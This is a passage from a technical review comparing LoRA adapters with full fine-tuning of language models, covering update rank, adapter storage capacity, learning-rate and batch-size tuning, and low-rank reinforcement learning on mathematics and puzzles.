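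### The rank training finds and the rank a task needs

Truncating an update to a given rank can give a worse solution than training at that rank, as happened when WeLore truncated whole weight matrices. *Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) compared the rank of full updates with the rank of adapters that achieved the same change.

They trained a transformer with 31 million parameters and a width of 256 on invented facts about 120,000 subjects, each with six randomly assigned properties. They then fine-tuned it to change some of these facts and keep the rest, and counted the directions needed to capture 95% of each full update. Changing one fact needed fewer than 40 directions. Changing ten needed many more, even when all ten changed from the same old value to the same new one. LoRA nevertheless made those ten identical changes with r = 32, which was also enough for one fact. Ten different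 changes required r = 64.

The rank of the full update also depended on how many of the model's six layers Iofinova and Alistarh trained. Training fewer layers lowered the rank of the larger updates, sometimes by a factor of 10, and the changes to individual facts still succeeded. The same task can therefore produce updates of very different rank. They conclude that the rank of a full update is not a helpful guide to choosing r.

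The model is tiny and the facts are artificial. The lowest adapter rank they tried was 32, so the true minimum may be lower. Kim and colleagues' experiment with RoBERTa-base supports the same conclusion on a real task. A penalty on the update greatly reduced its rank without hurting test accuracy.

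## When does LoRA match full fine-tuning?

LoRA performs nearly as well as full fine-tuning when the adapter is large relative to the training data, covers the MLP layers and is trained with a suitable learning rate. It falls clearly behind when trained on billions of tokens of new text. It has also fallen behind on some much smaller datasets, where a shortage of trained parameters doesn't explain the gap.

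### Code and mathematics on Llama-2-7B

Biderman and colleagues compared LoRA and full fine-tuning on code and mathematics. Continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. Instruction tuning used 110,000 programming questions with answers (73 million tokens) or 395,000 mathematics questions with answers (103 million tokens). The adapters covered every attention and MLP matrix. The table gives accuracy on HumanEval for code and on GSM8K for mathematics, after 20 billion tokens of pretraining or four passes over the instruction data.

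| Training data | r = 16 | r = 64 | r = 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 16.2% | 19.6% | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 15.8% | 16.3% | 20.2% | 29.3% |
| Code instructions | 35.8% | 41.7% | 49.8% | 47.0% |
| Mathematics instructions | 58.0% | 62.4% | 62.5% | 64.2% |

In continued pretraining, LoRA did not match full fine-tuning at any rank. On code, rank 256 needed 20 billion tokens to roughly match the 21.8% that full fine-tuning reached with 4 billion. On code instructions, rank 256 matched full fine-tuning, which peaked at 49.7% after eight passes over the data, but the more common ranks of 16 and 64 did not. When the models sampled more varied answers, however, full fine-tuning solved more problems than rank 256 unless each model had 64 or more attempts.

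The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning nearly disappeared after training on a broad mixture of 326,000 conversations and exercises. Rank-16 adapters scored within one standard error of full fine-tuning on a test of chat quality, although that test has only 80 questions.

### Training curves for ranks 1 to 512

Thinking Machines reached a conclusion more favourable to LoRA about a year later. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one pass over the Tulu 3 instruction dataset and part of the OpenThoughts3 reasoning dataset. They varied the rank from 1 to 512, tried a range of learning rates in every condition, and compared losses instead of benchmark scores.

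At high ranks, LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly the same loss curve, with loss falling linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Low-rank LoRA followed this curve at first, then improved more slowly. The lower the rank, the sooner this slowdown began. The match at high rank was not always exact. On a 1-billion-parameter model, high-rank LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and worse on the other.

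#### Learning rate

LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning (9.8 times in a fit to 14 models). Thinking Machines has no satisfactory theory for this number. The best rate hardly depended on rank, varying by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512, and Thinking Machines can explain why. BA is a sum of r rank-1 pieces, and with α held fixed, the factor α/r turns that sum into an average. At the start of training, every piece has the same expected change, so the average change is the same for any r.

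Runs shorter than about 100 steps seemed to need a factor closer to 15. B starts at zero, so changes to A have almost no effect until B has grown, and a short run spends much of its time in this slow phase.

The tenfold rule applies only to the usual way of setting up LoRA. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, analysed other choices and tested them on language and image models:

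| Matrix that starts random | Multiplier on BA | Best learning rate as rank rises |
|---|---|---|
| A | shrinks as 1/r | about constant |
| A | constant | falls as 1/√r |
| B | constant, equal to 1 | about constant, and close to full fine-tuning's |

With the last of these setups, multiplying the full fine-tuning rate by ten would make it far too high.

#### Layers and batch size

Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, and many later users copied them. Thinking Machines found that attention-only LoRA learns more slowly, even on small datasets, and that a higher rank does not make up for it. On Llama-3.1-8B, attention adapters of rank 256 (about 250 million parameters) did worse than MLP adapters of rank 128 (about 240 million). Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters brought no gain. Biderman and colleagues also found that most of the benefit came from the MLP.

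Thinking Machines suggest an explanation based on the linear approximation to fine-tuning, in which training depends on dot products between the gradients of different tokens. The layers with the most parameters contribute most to these dot products, so adapting those layers reproduces the early course of full fine-tuning, while adapting only attention does not.

On 10,000 reasoning examples, LoRA's loss also rose further above full fine-tuning's as the batch size grew, and raising the rank did not help. Thinking Machines attribute this to training a product of two matrices instead of one matrix. Both methods reached their best loss with small batches, so this matters mainly to people who use large batches for speed.

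### Does the adapter run out of room?

Thinking Machines explains why low ranks leave the common curve by comparing how much information an adapter can store with how much the data contain. Experiments with synthetic facts suggest that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. The total loss over the first pass through a dataset is an upper bound on the bits needed to memorize it. For language data, this bound is usually about 1 bit per token.

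Applying LoRA to all the attention and MLP matrices in Llama-2-7B adds about 2.5 million parameters per unit of rank. Each of the 32 layers adds 32,768 for its four attention matrices and 45,312 for its three MLP matrices.

| Rank | Adapter parameters | Capacity at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40 million | 80 million bits |
| 64 | 160 million | 320 million bits |
| 256 | 640 million | 1.28 billion bits |

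By this estimate, a rank-256 LoRA should reach capacity after about 1.3 billion tokens. The results of Biderman and colleagues fit that timing. When they pretrained on code, rank 256 trailed full fine-tuning by about one point at 500 million tokens, three at 1 billion and six at 4 billion.

Other results from the same runs are hard to explain by limited adapter capacity. After 1 billion tokens, ranks 16, 64 and 256 scored 14.1%, 14.1% and 14.3%, although their capacities differ by up to a factor of 16. None had improved since 250 million tokens, while full fine-tuning had risen from 15.2% to 17.2%. If capacity were the limit, the adapters should have improved first and slowed down later, with rank 16 slowing long before rank 256. Instead, they appear to have learned slowly from the start. A likely reason is that Biderman and colleagues used the same learning rate for LoRA and full fine-tuning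 in this setting, although their own sweeps on instruction data favoured a rate 10 to 20 times higher for LoRA.

In pretraining on mathematics, where LoRA's learning rate was four times that of full fine-tuning, the results fit the capacity estimate better. LoRA at rank 256 kept up with full fine-tuning for 2 billion tokens, scoring 17.0% against 15.8%. It then fell behind, scoring 19.3% against 22.4% at 4 billion tokens and trailing by nine points at 20 billion.

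The results on the instruction data are mixed. The mathematics set has 103 million tokens, which exceeds the capacity of rank 16 but is well within that of rank 64, and the scores are consistent with this. The code set has only 73 million tokens, less than a quarter of what rank 64 could store, yet rank 64 scored eight points below rank 256. Repeated passes add nothing new to store, and the true requirement is probably even lower, since 1 bit per token is what perfect memorization would take. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so small differences are unreliable, but scores increased with rank from the first pass onward.

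#### Measuring capacity directly

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how many bits adapters can store. They trained adapters on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each sequence contains exactly 704 bits, and an adapter can predict it better than chance only by memorizing it. The table gives results for a model with 2.2 million parameters after 256,000 steps.

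| Trained part | Parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| All matrices, r = 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| MLP, r = 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| All matrices, r = 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| Attention, r = 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| All matrices, r = 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |

The assumption of 2 bits per parameter is therefore reasonable, and slightly conservative for adapters that include the MLP. Of the three adapters with about 37,000 parameters, the one with the highest rank stored the least, because it covered only attention. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, MLP adapters stored more than four times as much per parameter as attention adapters of about the same size. Adapting the MLP therefore helps partly because MLP adapters can store more per parameter, even when the data has no linguistic structure.

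Rank still had some effect of its own. Among adapters on all matrices, storage per parameter rose from 2.39 bits at rank 1 to 3.40 at rank 16. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) also found that capacity is finite and grows with rank, but in its tests lower ranks could store more per parameter. That study tested knowledge instead of random tokens, so the two results are not directly comparable.

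Adapters also take many training steps to approach their capacity. When Tan and colleagues gave a rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B more random-token sequences than it could hold, it had stored 13% of their content after 2,000 steps and 51% after 16,000. Biderman and colleagues' four passes over the code instructions took at most about 2,300 steps. If their rank-64 adapter had likewise used only a quarter of its capacity by then, it would have held about 80 million bits, barely more than the estimate for the dataset. Random tokens are probably slower to learn than code, because the model first has to unlearn its confident predictions about ordinary text. Even so, the comparison shows that an adapter with four times as many parameters as a dataset requires may have little usable capacity to spare in a short run.

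### Parameters, rank or optimization?

An adapter can fail because it has too few parameters, because its rank is too low, or because training does not find a good product BA. The first two limits are different but easy to confuse, since raising r increases both the rank and the number of parameters. A few trained numbers can produce a full-rank update, as in the experiments on intrinsic dimension, and LoRA can only approximate such an update. Conversely, even a rank-1 update to one large matrix could store thousands of bits.

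The clearest sign so far of a rank limit comes from Iofinova and Alistarh's tiny model, where ten different changes needed a higher adapter rank than ten identical ones. Ten facts contain far too little information to fill even the smaller adapter, so storage capacity doesn't explain the difference.

Poor optimization is easier to demonstrate, because changing the learning rate doesn't change the rank or the number of parameters. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) trained rank-32 adapters on a task that requires combining learned steps, and counted a problem as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded. Full fine-tuning solved 20.4% of problems. LoRA with the same learning rate solved 4.8%, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that the task needs a high rank. At four times that learning rate, two LoRA runs solved 17.4% and 17.8%, within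 the normal variation between full fine-tuning runs.

A similar problem may also explain the poor result of rank 64 on code instructions. Biderman and colleagues set α to 2r, so the multiplier α/r stayed at 2 and the pieces of BA were summed rather than averaged. By Thinking Machines' argument, the first change to the weights is then proportional to rank times learning rate. With the learning rates Biderman and colleagues list, that change was about twice as large at rank 256 as at rank 64, and eight times as large as at rank 16. Higher ranks therefore also learned faster at the start, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of rank itself.

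Biderman and colleagues made this choice because, at rank 256, α = 512 beat α = 256 and α = 32 at every learning rate they tried. Thinking Machines, however, could not improve on α = 32. They show that under Adam, α matters only through its effect on the size of the first updates and the number of steps before A moves far from its random start. Raising α and lowering the learning rate to compensate keeps A near its start for longer. Biderman and colleagues used a different optimizer, Lion, and different data, so the best α may differ between the two studies.

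*Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) reports the strongest recent evidence against LoRA. It trained Qwen3-8B to follow multi-step procedures in customer conversations and used another language model to grade the results. With 2,700 training conversations on insurance claims, LoRA at rank 128 scored 2.10 for task success, while full fine-tuning scored 4.47.

A lack of parameters cannot explain the gap, because a rank-128 adapter on all layers of this model has about 350 million parameters, enough to store about 260,000 bits per conversation. The title attributes the gap to low rank, but quadrupling the rank from 32 to 128 only reduced the average gap from 2.17 to 1.93. We would expect such a small improvement if optimization were poor, although it could also mean that the task needs a rank far above 128. A learning-rate sweep at each rank would be the first test to run.

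### Replications and larger comparisons

Smaller replications mostly support Thinking Machines' findings. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* trained Qwen3-4B on 6,400 examples and found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning, again with about ten times the learning rate, though low ranks worked best at somewhat lower rates. When Baseten (2025) trained models to write clinical notes, ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while ranks 8 and above still matched it. Those examples contain about 30 million answer tokens. By the capacity estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters would need a rank of about 6 to learn that much, and a larger model would need a lower rank.

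*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) is the largest of the recent comparisons. It covers nine Qwen3 and Llama models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, trained on four customer datasets of 5,000 examples each, with rank-64 LoRA adapters on all layers. Full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but the difference was small. LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the base model. At standard settings, the average gap in loss shrank from 0.008 (about 0.8% in perplexity) at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.003 (about 0.3%) at 32 billion.

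They then varied the rank on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, using two of the datasets:

| Rank | Loss compared with rank 64 |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.006 to 0.010 higher |
| 16 | 0.003 to 0.006 higher |
| 32 | 0.001 to 0.003 higher |
| 128 | between 0.0008 lower and 0.0004 higher |

Rank therefore stopped mattering at around 64 in these short runs. All the runs used the same learning rate, so tuning it separately for each rank might shrink the differences further. The datasets may also suit LoRA, because they consist of model-written answers revised until they passed an evaluation. Training on such answers probably requires less change to a model than training on code or text in an unfamiliar style.

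O'Neill and colleagues found that LoRA's best learning rate was 0.001 at every model size, about 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, whereas Thinking Machines found a ratio of about 10. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because O'Neill and colleagues tried rates roughly a factor of three apart, which makes 10 and 33 neighbouring ratios in their search. Their runs were also short, which favours higher rates, and they lowered the learning rate gradually during training, while Thinking Machines kept it constant. When O'Neill and colleagues tried a constant rate, 0.001 did clearly worse than it had with the gradual decline.

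Batch size can matter as much as rank. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Beware of the Batch Size*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 100,000 mathematics examples. Even with the best learning rate they found for each batch size, accuracy varied by more than ten points across batch sizes. Very small batches were not always best. The best batch size hardly depended on rank or model size, but larger datasets allowed larger batches.

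Poor tuning has also made research on LoRA variants hard to interpret. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, examined 64 papers on these variants and found only one that tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together. When they tuned the learning rate for nine variants and plain LoRA, the best results of all ten methods were within one or two percentage points of each other. He, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, reached a similar conclusion from more than 3,000 experiments. So if a variant beats LoRA at one learning rate, LoRA's low rank isn't necessarily the problem.

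Claims that LoRA equals full fine-tuning need the same caution. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites evidence that early reports of equal performance often chose the best checkpoint using the same data they reported scores on, and rarely tested whether differences were significant. It also cites a comparison on more than 100 tasks in which LoRA averaged 1.96 points below full fine-tuning on T5-base, an older, smaller model.

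### How much computation does LoRA save?

Thinking Machines calculate that LoRA needs slightly more than two thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning. For an N × N matrix and one token, full fine-tuning takes N² multiplications to compute the output, N² to pass the gradient back to the previous layer and N² to compute the gradient for the weights. LoRA keeps the first two and replaces the third with work on the thin matrices, which takes 6Nr. The ratio is

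(2N² + 6Nr) / 3N² = 2/3 + 2r/N

For N = 4,096, this gives 67% at rank 16 but 79% at rank 256, and the saving disappears at about rank 683.

LoRA saves memory more dependably than time, since less arithmetic does not always make training faster. Biderman and colleagues found that standard implementations of LoRA tended to run more slowly than full fine-tuning at the same batch size. According to He and colleagues, LoRA actually adds arithmetic and is noticeably slower on a single GPU. This conflicts with Thinking Machines' count, which is correct as long as the software skips computing the gradient of the frozen weights. On many GPUs, LoRA can still be faster because the GPUs exchange less data.

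### Choosing the rank, layers and learning rate

For supervised fine-tuning, these results support the following procedure:

1. Adapt all the attention and MLP matrices. If memory is short, drop the attention adapters first.
2. Count the tokens in the answers the model will train on. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* recommends at least as many adapter parameters as such tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 2.6 million adapter parameters per unit of rank, 20,000 answers of 500 tokens would need rank 4.
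3. Treat that number as a minimum. Rank 32 or 64 costs little more and allows for short training runs, and code may need 256. If the rule calls for a rank of many hundreds, use full fine-tuning. For 20 billion tokens on Llama-2-7B, it would call for rank 8,000, almost twice the width of the model.
4. Set α to 32 and start with ten times the learning rate that works for full fine-tuning. Try rates about three times higher and three times lower, and extend the search if the best one is at the edge.
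5. Start with a batch of 16 or 32 examples, and search for the learning rate again after any large change in batch size. A smaller model with a low rank can serve for choosing the batch size, provided it trains on the full dataset.
6. Repeat the best run with four times the rank, keeping α and the order of the data the same, and compare the losses on held-out text.

With α fixed, the two curves in step 6 should nearly match at first. If they still do at the end, the lower rank is probably enough. If the lower-rank run falls behind partway through, its adapter is too small for the data. Comparing adapters of equal size but different rank, such as rank 64 on every layer and rank 128 on every second layer, can help show whether it lacks parameters or rank. The comparison is imperfect because it also changes which layers train.

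If both ranks give equally poor results, raising the rank further is unlikely to help, and the learning rate and batch size are the first things to check. Comparing the two ranks also can't expose a problem that affects both. Fully fine-tuning a smaller model from the same family on the same data takes less compute and gives an estimate of how much performance LoRA is losing.

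## Does reinforcement learning need only a low-rank change?

On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning with a rank-1 change to each weight matrix has often matched full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning itself produces higher-rank changes, but these problems often don't require them. There is much less evidence from other tasks, and a low-rank adapter did clearly worse in one test on logic puzzles.

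In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model writes several answers to each problem, and a program gives each a reward, usually 1 if correct and 0 if not. Training then makes answers that scored above the average for their problem more likely, and the others less likely.

### Rank 1 on mathematics

John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B in this way on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. They chose Llama because recent Qwen models were pretrained on data meant to improve mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds. They tried a range of learning rates for each adapter rank and for full fine-tuning. Even at rank 1, LoRA matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning, within the considerable noise of such runs, and it worked over a wider range of learning rates. As in supervised training,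 LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and adapting only the attention matrices gave worse results.

They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, a much larger set of generally harder problems. With the best learning rate for each setting, the training curves of all the LoRA ranks and of full fine-tuning were almost identical. Scores on AIME, a difficult American school competition, were also similar. Both kinds of training led the model to write longer answers in which it backtracked and checked its work. The 8,192-token limit on answers reduced performance, so the run does not test whether LoRA would still match full fine-tuning with longer reasoning.

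### One bit per episode

Thinking Machines had expected this result because rewards contain so little information. In supervised training, an answer of several thousand tokens can provide thousands of bits, whereas a reward of 0 or 1 provides at most one bit for each attempt at a problem. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so the rewards contained at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on all layers of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store about 6 million bits, nearly 20 times as many as the rewards contained.

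The same count suggests that much longer runs would also fit in a low-rank adapter. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained base, trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million episodes. Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result.

The argument can be made more precise for policy gradient methods, the family that includes most current algorithms. Each episode contributes G = S × Adv to the gradient. S is the gradient of the log-probability of the model's answer. Adv, the advantage, is a single number that measures how much better the answer scored than the others. Let R be the unknown reward function, which determines which answers count as correct. Then

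I(G; R) ≤ I(S, Adv; R) = I(Adv; R | S) ≤ H(Adv)

Here I is the number of bits of information one quantity provides about another, H is entropy, and both are conditional on the training so far.

1. The first step is the data-processing inequality: computing G from S and Adv cannot add information about R.
2. The second holds because S alone reveals nothing new about R. The model writes its answer before the program checks it.
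3. The third holds because no quantity can reveal more bits than its own entropy. If the advantage takes B possible values, that is at most log₂ B bits.

The actual amount of information is often smaller. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, each reward carries 0.47 bits, and if it never succeeds, the rewards carry none. The limit applies only to policy gradients with a single reward per episode. Thinking Machines notes that a method that also learns to predict its environment could extract more information.

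The argument also limits the information in an update, not its rank. S is a sum of rank-1 pieces, one per token, so a long answer can give it full rank. Multiplying S by an advantage of 1 or −1 adds one bit about the reward function and leaves the rank unchanged. S also depends on random details of what the model wrote. A full-rank update can therefore contain very little information about the task, so we can't use the bit count to predict what rank full fine-tuning will produce.

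### Nearly full rank, or rank 1?

Two sets of measurements on fully trained updates seem to contradict each other. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after reinforcement learning or preference training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. The updates nevertheless had almost full rank:

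| Model | Training | Unchanged weights | Average rank of update |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Math 7B | GRPO, on checkable answers | 68.5% | 99.4% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME, which also rewards steps | 77.0% | 99.5% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO, on preferences | 81.4% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3 8B | KTO, on answers marked good or bad | 81.2% | 99.2% |

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (Balashov, 2025) also reports updates that are sparse but have more than 99% of full rank. It uses largely the same models and algorithms, so it is weak independent confirmation.

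Cai and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. As in their supervised tests, they kept only the strongest direction of each matrix's update, rescaled it to the full update's norm and added it to the base model. On average, the resulting rank-1 models had 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy. The method also worked outside mathematics. After training on Kuhn poker, a very simple card game, the full model won 65% of its games and the rank-1 version won 62%.

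They describe this as recovering over 99% of the gain, but the figure is a ratio of accuracies, which includes what the base model could already do. The share of the gain recovered is only slightly lower here. One model scored 62.25% on MATH-500 after a twentieth of its training and 80.95% when fully trained. Keeping 99.17% of the final accuracy would preserve about 96% of that improvement.

It is also not entirely clear how broad the evidence is, because Cai and colleagues report 8 models and 7 algorithms in the abstract but 13 models and 10 algorithms in the introduction. The seven appear to be five reinforcement learning algorithms plus supervised fine-tuning and distillation (training on another model's outputs). The ten methods in the appendix add DPO, a second form of distillation and self-play on games, so the result rests on five or six reinforcement learning algorithms.

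#### Does the strongest direction dominate?

The strongest direction does not dominate the update's energy. The table shows its share of the update's norm and its approximate share of the energy, which is the square of the norm share. The last column shows the rescaled rank-1 version's MATH-500 accuracy as a percentage of the full model's.

| Training | Norm of update | Share of norm | Share of energy | Accuracy kept |
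|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (DAPO) | 0.01 | 19.3% | 3.7% | 100% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 1.3% | 62% |
| Distillation on the model's own answers | 1.46 | 10.5% | 1.1% | 56% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.75 | 7.7% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Distillation on another model's answers | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Even in weight updates from reinforcement learning, about 96% of the energy lies outside the strongest direction. The strongest 1% of directions hold only about 13% of the energy, compared with about 4% in a square random matrix. Cai and colleagues call these updates approximately low-rank, but their results show only that the updates are more concentrated than noise.

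Rescaling also makes the strongest direction about five times as strong as it was in the trained update, where it had only 0.19 times the norm of the full update. When Cai and colleagues varied its size, accuracy rose quickly at first and peaked at about 0.7 times the full update's norm. The experiment therefore shows that a strengthened rank-1 change is enough, but it doesn't show that this direction produced nearly all of the gain in the original model.

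The contrast with supervised fine-tuning may come partly from the size of the updates. Accuracy falls steadily as the norm of the update rises, but the share of the update in its strongest direction does not explain how the methods rank. For example, distillation on another model's answers gave a more concentrated update than DPO but kept far less accuracy. The rescaling damages a model when the update is large but probably does little harm when the update is tiny.

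Cai and colleagues found that the strongest direction also changes predictably during training, along a nearly straight path. They extrapolated that path from the first 40% of a DAPO run, which raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 46.3% to 53.3%, close to the fully trained model's 53.4%. With another algorithm, GRPO, the extrapolated model reached 49.4% and the fully trained model 51.5%. The extrapolation used MATH-500 accuracies, so the result on that benchmark is not an independent test.

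### How both results can be true

Mukherjee counted all the directions in the update, including the weak ones, while Cai tested whether the weak ones are necessary by adding only a rank-1 change to the base model. An update can have 99% of full rank even though one of its directions, strengthened, would work as well alone. As with supervised updates, a direction's energy is a poor guide to its function, since here a model could lose 96% of the update's energy and perform as well as before.

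Storing weights as 16-bit numbers makes the count even harder to interpret. Reinforcement learning steps are small, often around 0.000003 per weight, and most are too small to change a stored bf16 value on their own. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* found that the gradients were dense even though the stored updates were sparse. This conflicts with Mukherjee and colleagues' conclusion that about 70% of the weights in one run stayed untouched throughout training.

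Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, also criticize how Mukherjee and colleagues counted changes. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two stored weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. But bf16 values near 0.001 are about 0.000008 apart, so their test would miss a change to the next value. Using a test that depends on the size of each weight, Zhu and colleagues found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) likewise found that every reinforcement learning algorithm it examined changed fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning did.

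Rounding only partly explains which weights change. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. The sets of changed weights overlapped more than chance would predict, which suggests that the pretrained model influences where the larger changes occur.

Setting small changes to zero can also raise the rank of an update. A 2 × 2 matrix of ones has rank 1, but setting two opposite corners to zero gives a matrix of rank 2. Suppose the true update is a large rank-1 matrix with no zero entries, and storing it keeps an irregularly scattered fifth of its entries and sets the rest to zero. The stored update then has the same rank as a matrix with ones where entries were kept and zeros elsewhere, which is nearly always full rank. A stored update with 99% of full rank could therefore come from a true update of very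 low rank, although it doesn't show that the true update was low-rank.

Much of the apparent rank of the DPO and reinforcement learning updates in OLMo 2 1B may come from rounding. Altaf found that their stable ranks were only 1.2% and 1.3% of the maximum, compared with 33.6% for noise, and that both updates were less than half a percent of the size of the weights. Altaf interprets the updates as a few real directions plus rounding error and draws no conclusion from them about preference training.

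Altaf avoided this problem by training Qwen2.5-0.5B using DPO with 32-bit weights. The weight change had 97% of full rank by the threshold count, but its stable rank was 5.3%, compared with 43.6% for noise. The long tail is therefore not just a product of rounding, at least for DPO. A control run used the same answer pairs but swapped the better and worse answers in a random half of them, which left no overall preference to learn. Its stable rank was 5.5%, so a low stable rank does not show that a model has learned the preferences. The same measurement for reinforcement learning on checkable answers would need a checkpoint saved in 32 bits.

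Restrictions other than low rank also work. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated a PRIME run, training only the weights that had changed the first time, and reached 72.2% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% for full training. Either a sparse update with nearly full rank or a dense update of rank 1 can be enough.

### Learning with 13 parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how far an adapter can shrink. Their method, TinyLoRA, takes the two strongest singular directions of each weight matrix and trains only how to recombine them:

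ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the SVD of W, and the small matrices P are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v, which several weight matrices can share. The update to each matrix has rank at most 2, and its directions are fixed before training begins.

Reinforcement learning raised the GSM8K accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% by training only 13 parameters, and to 95% with 120. Supervised fine-tuning reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. The 13 parameters take up 208 bits, while the rewards in this run could have supplied up to 90,000 bits (7,500 problems, 4 attempts each, 3 passes). A model can therefore need far less information than the limit of one bit per episode allows.

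Part of the gain may have little to do with mathematical ability. Morris and colleagues also cite an earlier study's score of 88.2% for the same untrained model, so the 76% may partly reflect the prompt or answer format. They suggest that the model already has the necessary knowledge and mainly learns a different style, such as writing longer solutions. Harder problems are a better test, and the table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after training on them.

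| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 13 | 50.1% | not given |
| 196 | 53.2% | 43.7% |
| 392 | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% | 55.0% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 59.5% |

The adapter size needed depends heavily on the starting model. For the instruct model, 196 parameters gave 87% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 196 parameters gave only 29%, and 100,352 gave 80%. Llama models generally needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and training fewer than five parameters barely helped the Llama models. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, and they note that Qwen's pretraining may have included similar problems.

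In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on chess using reinforcement learning with LoRA, which raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61%. The learned update had an average effective rank of 2.5 out of a possible 32. Move quality did not improve, so this shows only that an update concentrated in a few directions was enough to learn the rules better.

### Where LoRA fails

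Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, found in November 2026 that raising the rank could make reinforcement learning fail. They trained Qwen3-8B for one pass over 5,399 of the hardest DeepMath problems:

| Rank | 1 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.3% | 78.1% | 77.3% | 73.1% | 4.7% | 2.3% | 77.3% |

The differences among the successful runs mean little, because full fine-tuning varied by about 7.6 points (one standard deviation) between random seeds. The collapse at rank 128 is far too large to be explained by this variation. It can't come from a lack of capacity either, since a rank-128 adapter can represent every update that a rank-1 adapter can. Kazakov and Javat used the same learning rate at every rank and point out that tuning it could change the rank at which training collapses. Thinking Machines trained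 the same base model at rank 128 without a collapse. With twice the batch size, and so half as many steps, rank 64 also collapsed in both runs.

Some failures have nothing to do with rank. A model that almost never finds a correct answer learns almost nothing from its rewards. Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus, another 8-billion-parameter model, stayed below 4% on these problems with every adapter that Kazakov and Javat tried.

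Their logic puzzles are the clearest case of low-rank LoRA falling behind full fine-tuning. After training on 10,000 puzzles from the Enigmata collection, LoRA at rank 8 solved 11.8% of the test puzzles, while full fine-tuning solved 19.1%. The rewards contained at most about 80,000 bits, at one bit per attempt. The LoRA adapter had 22 million parameters, so its storage capacity was not the limit. An adapter of similar size that can make high-rank changes solved 20.6%, which is consistent with these puzzles needing a higher-rank change.

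That experiment used one random seed and one LoRA rank, and the 7.3-point gap is about as large as the variation Kazakov and Javat saw between seeds on mathematics. Poor optimization could also explain the gap, as it probably explains the collapse at high rank. Repeating the puzzle runs at several ranks, with several seeds and a separate learning-rate search at each rank, would show whether low rank is the cause.

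## Does equal performance mean an equal solution?

Two fine-tuned models can score the same on a task but differ in how much of the base model's ability they have forgotten. LoRA often adds a few strong new directions to a weight matrix, which full fine-tuning rarely does, and there is good evidence that these directions contribute to forgetting. In many comparisons LoRA still forgets less than full fine-tuning, but the result depends heavily on the learning rate, α and how much each model has learned.

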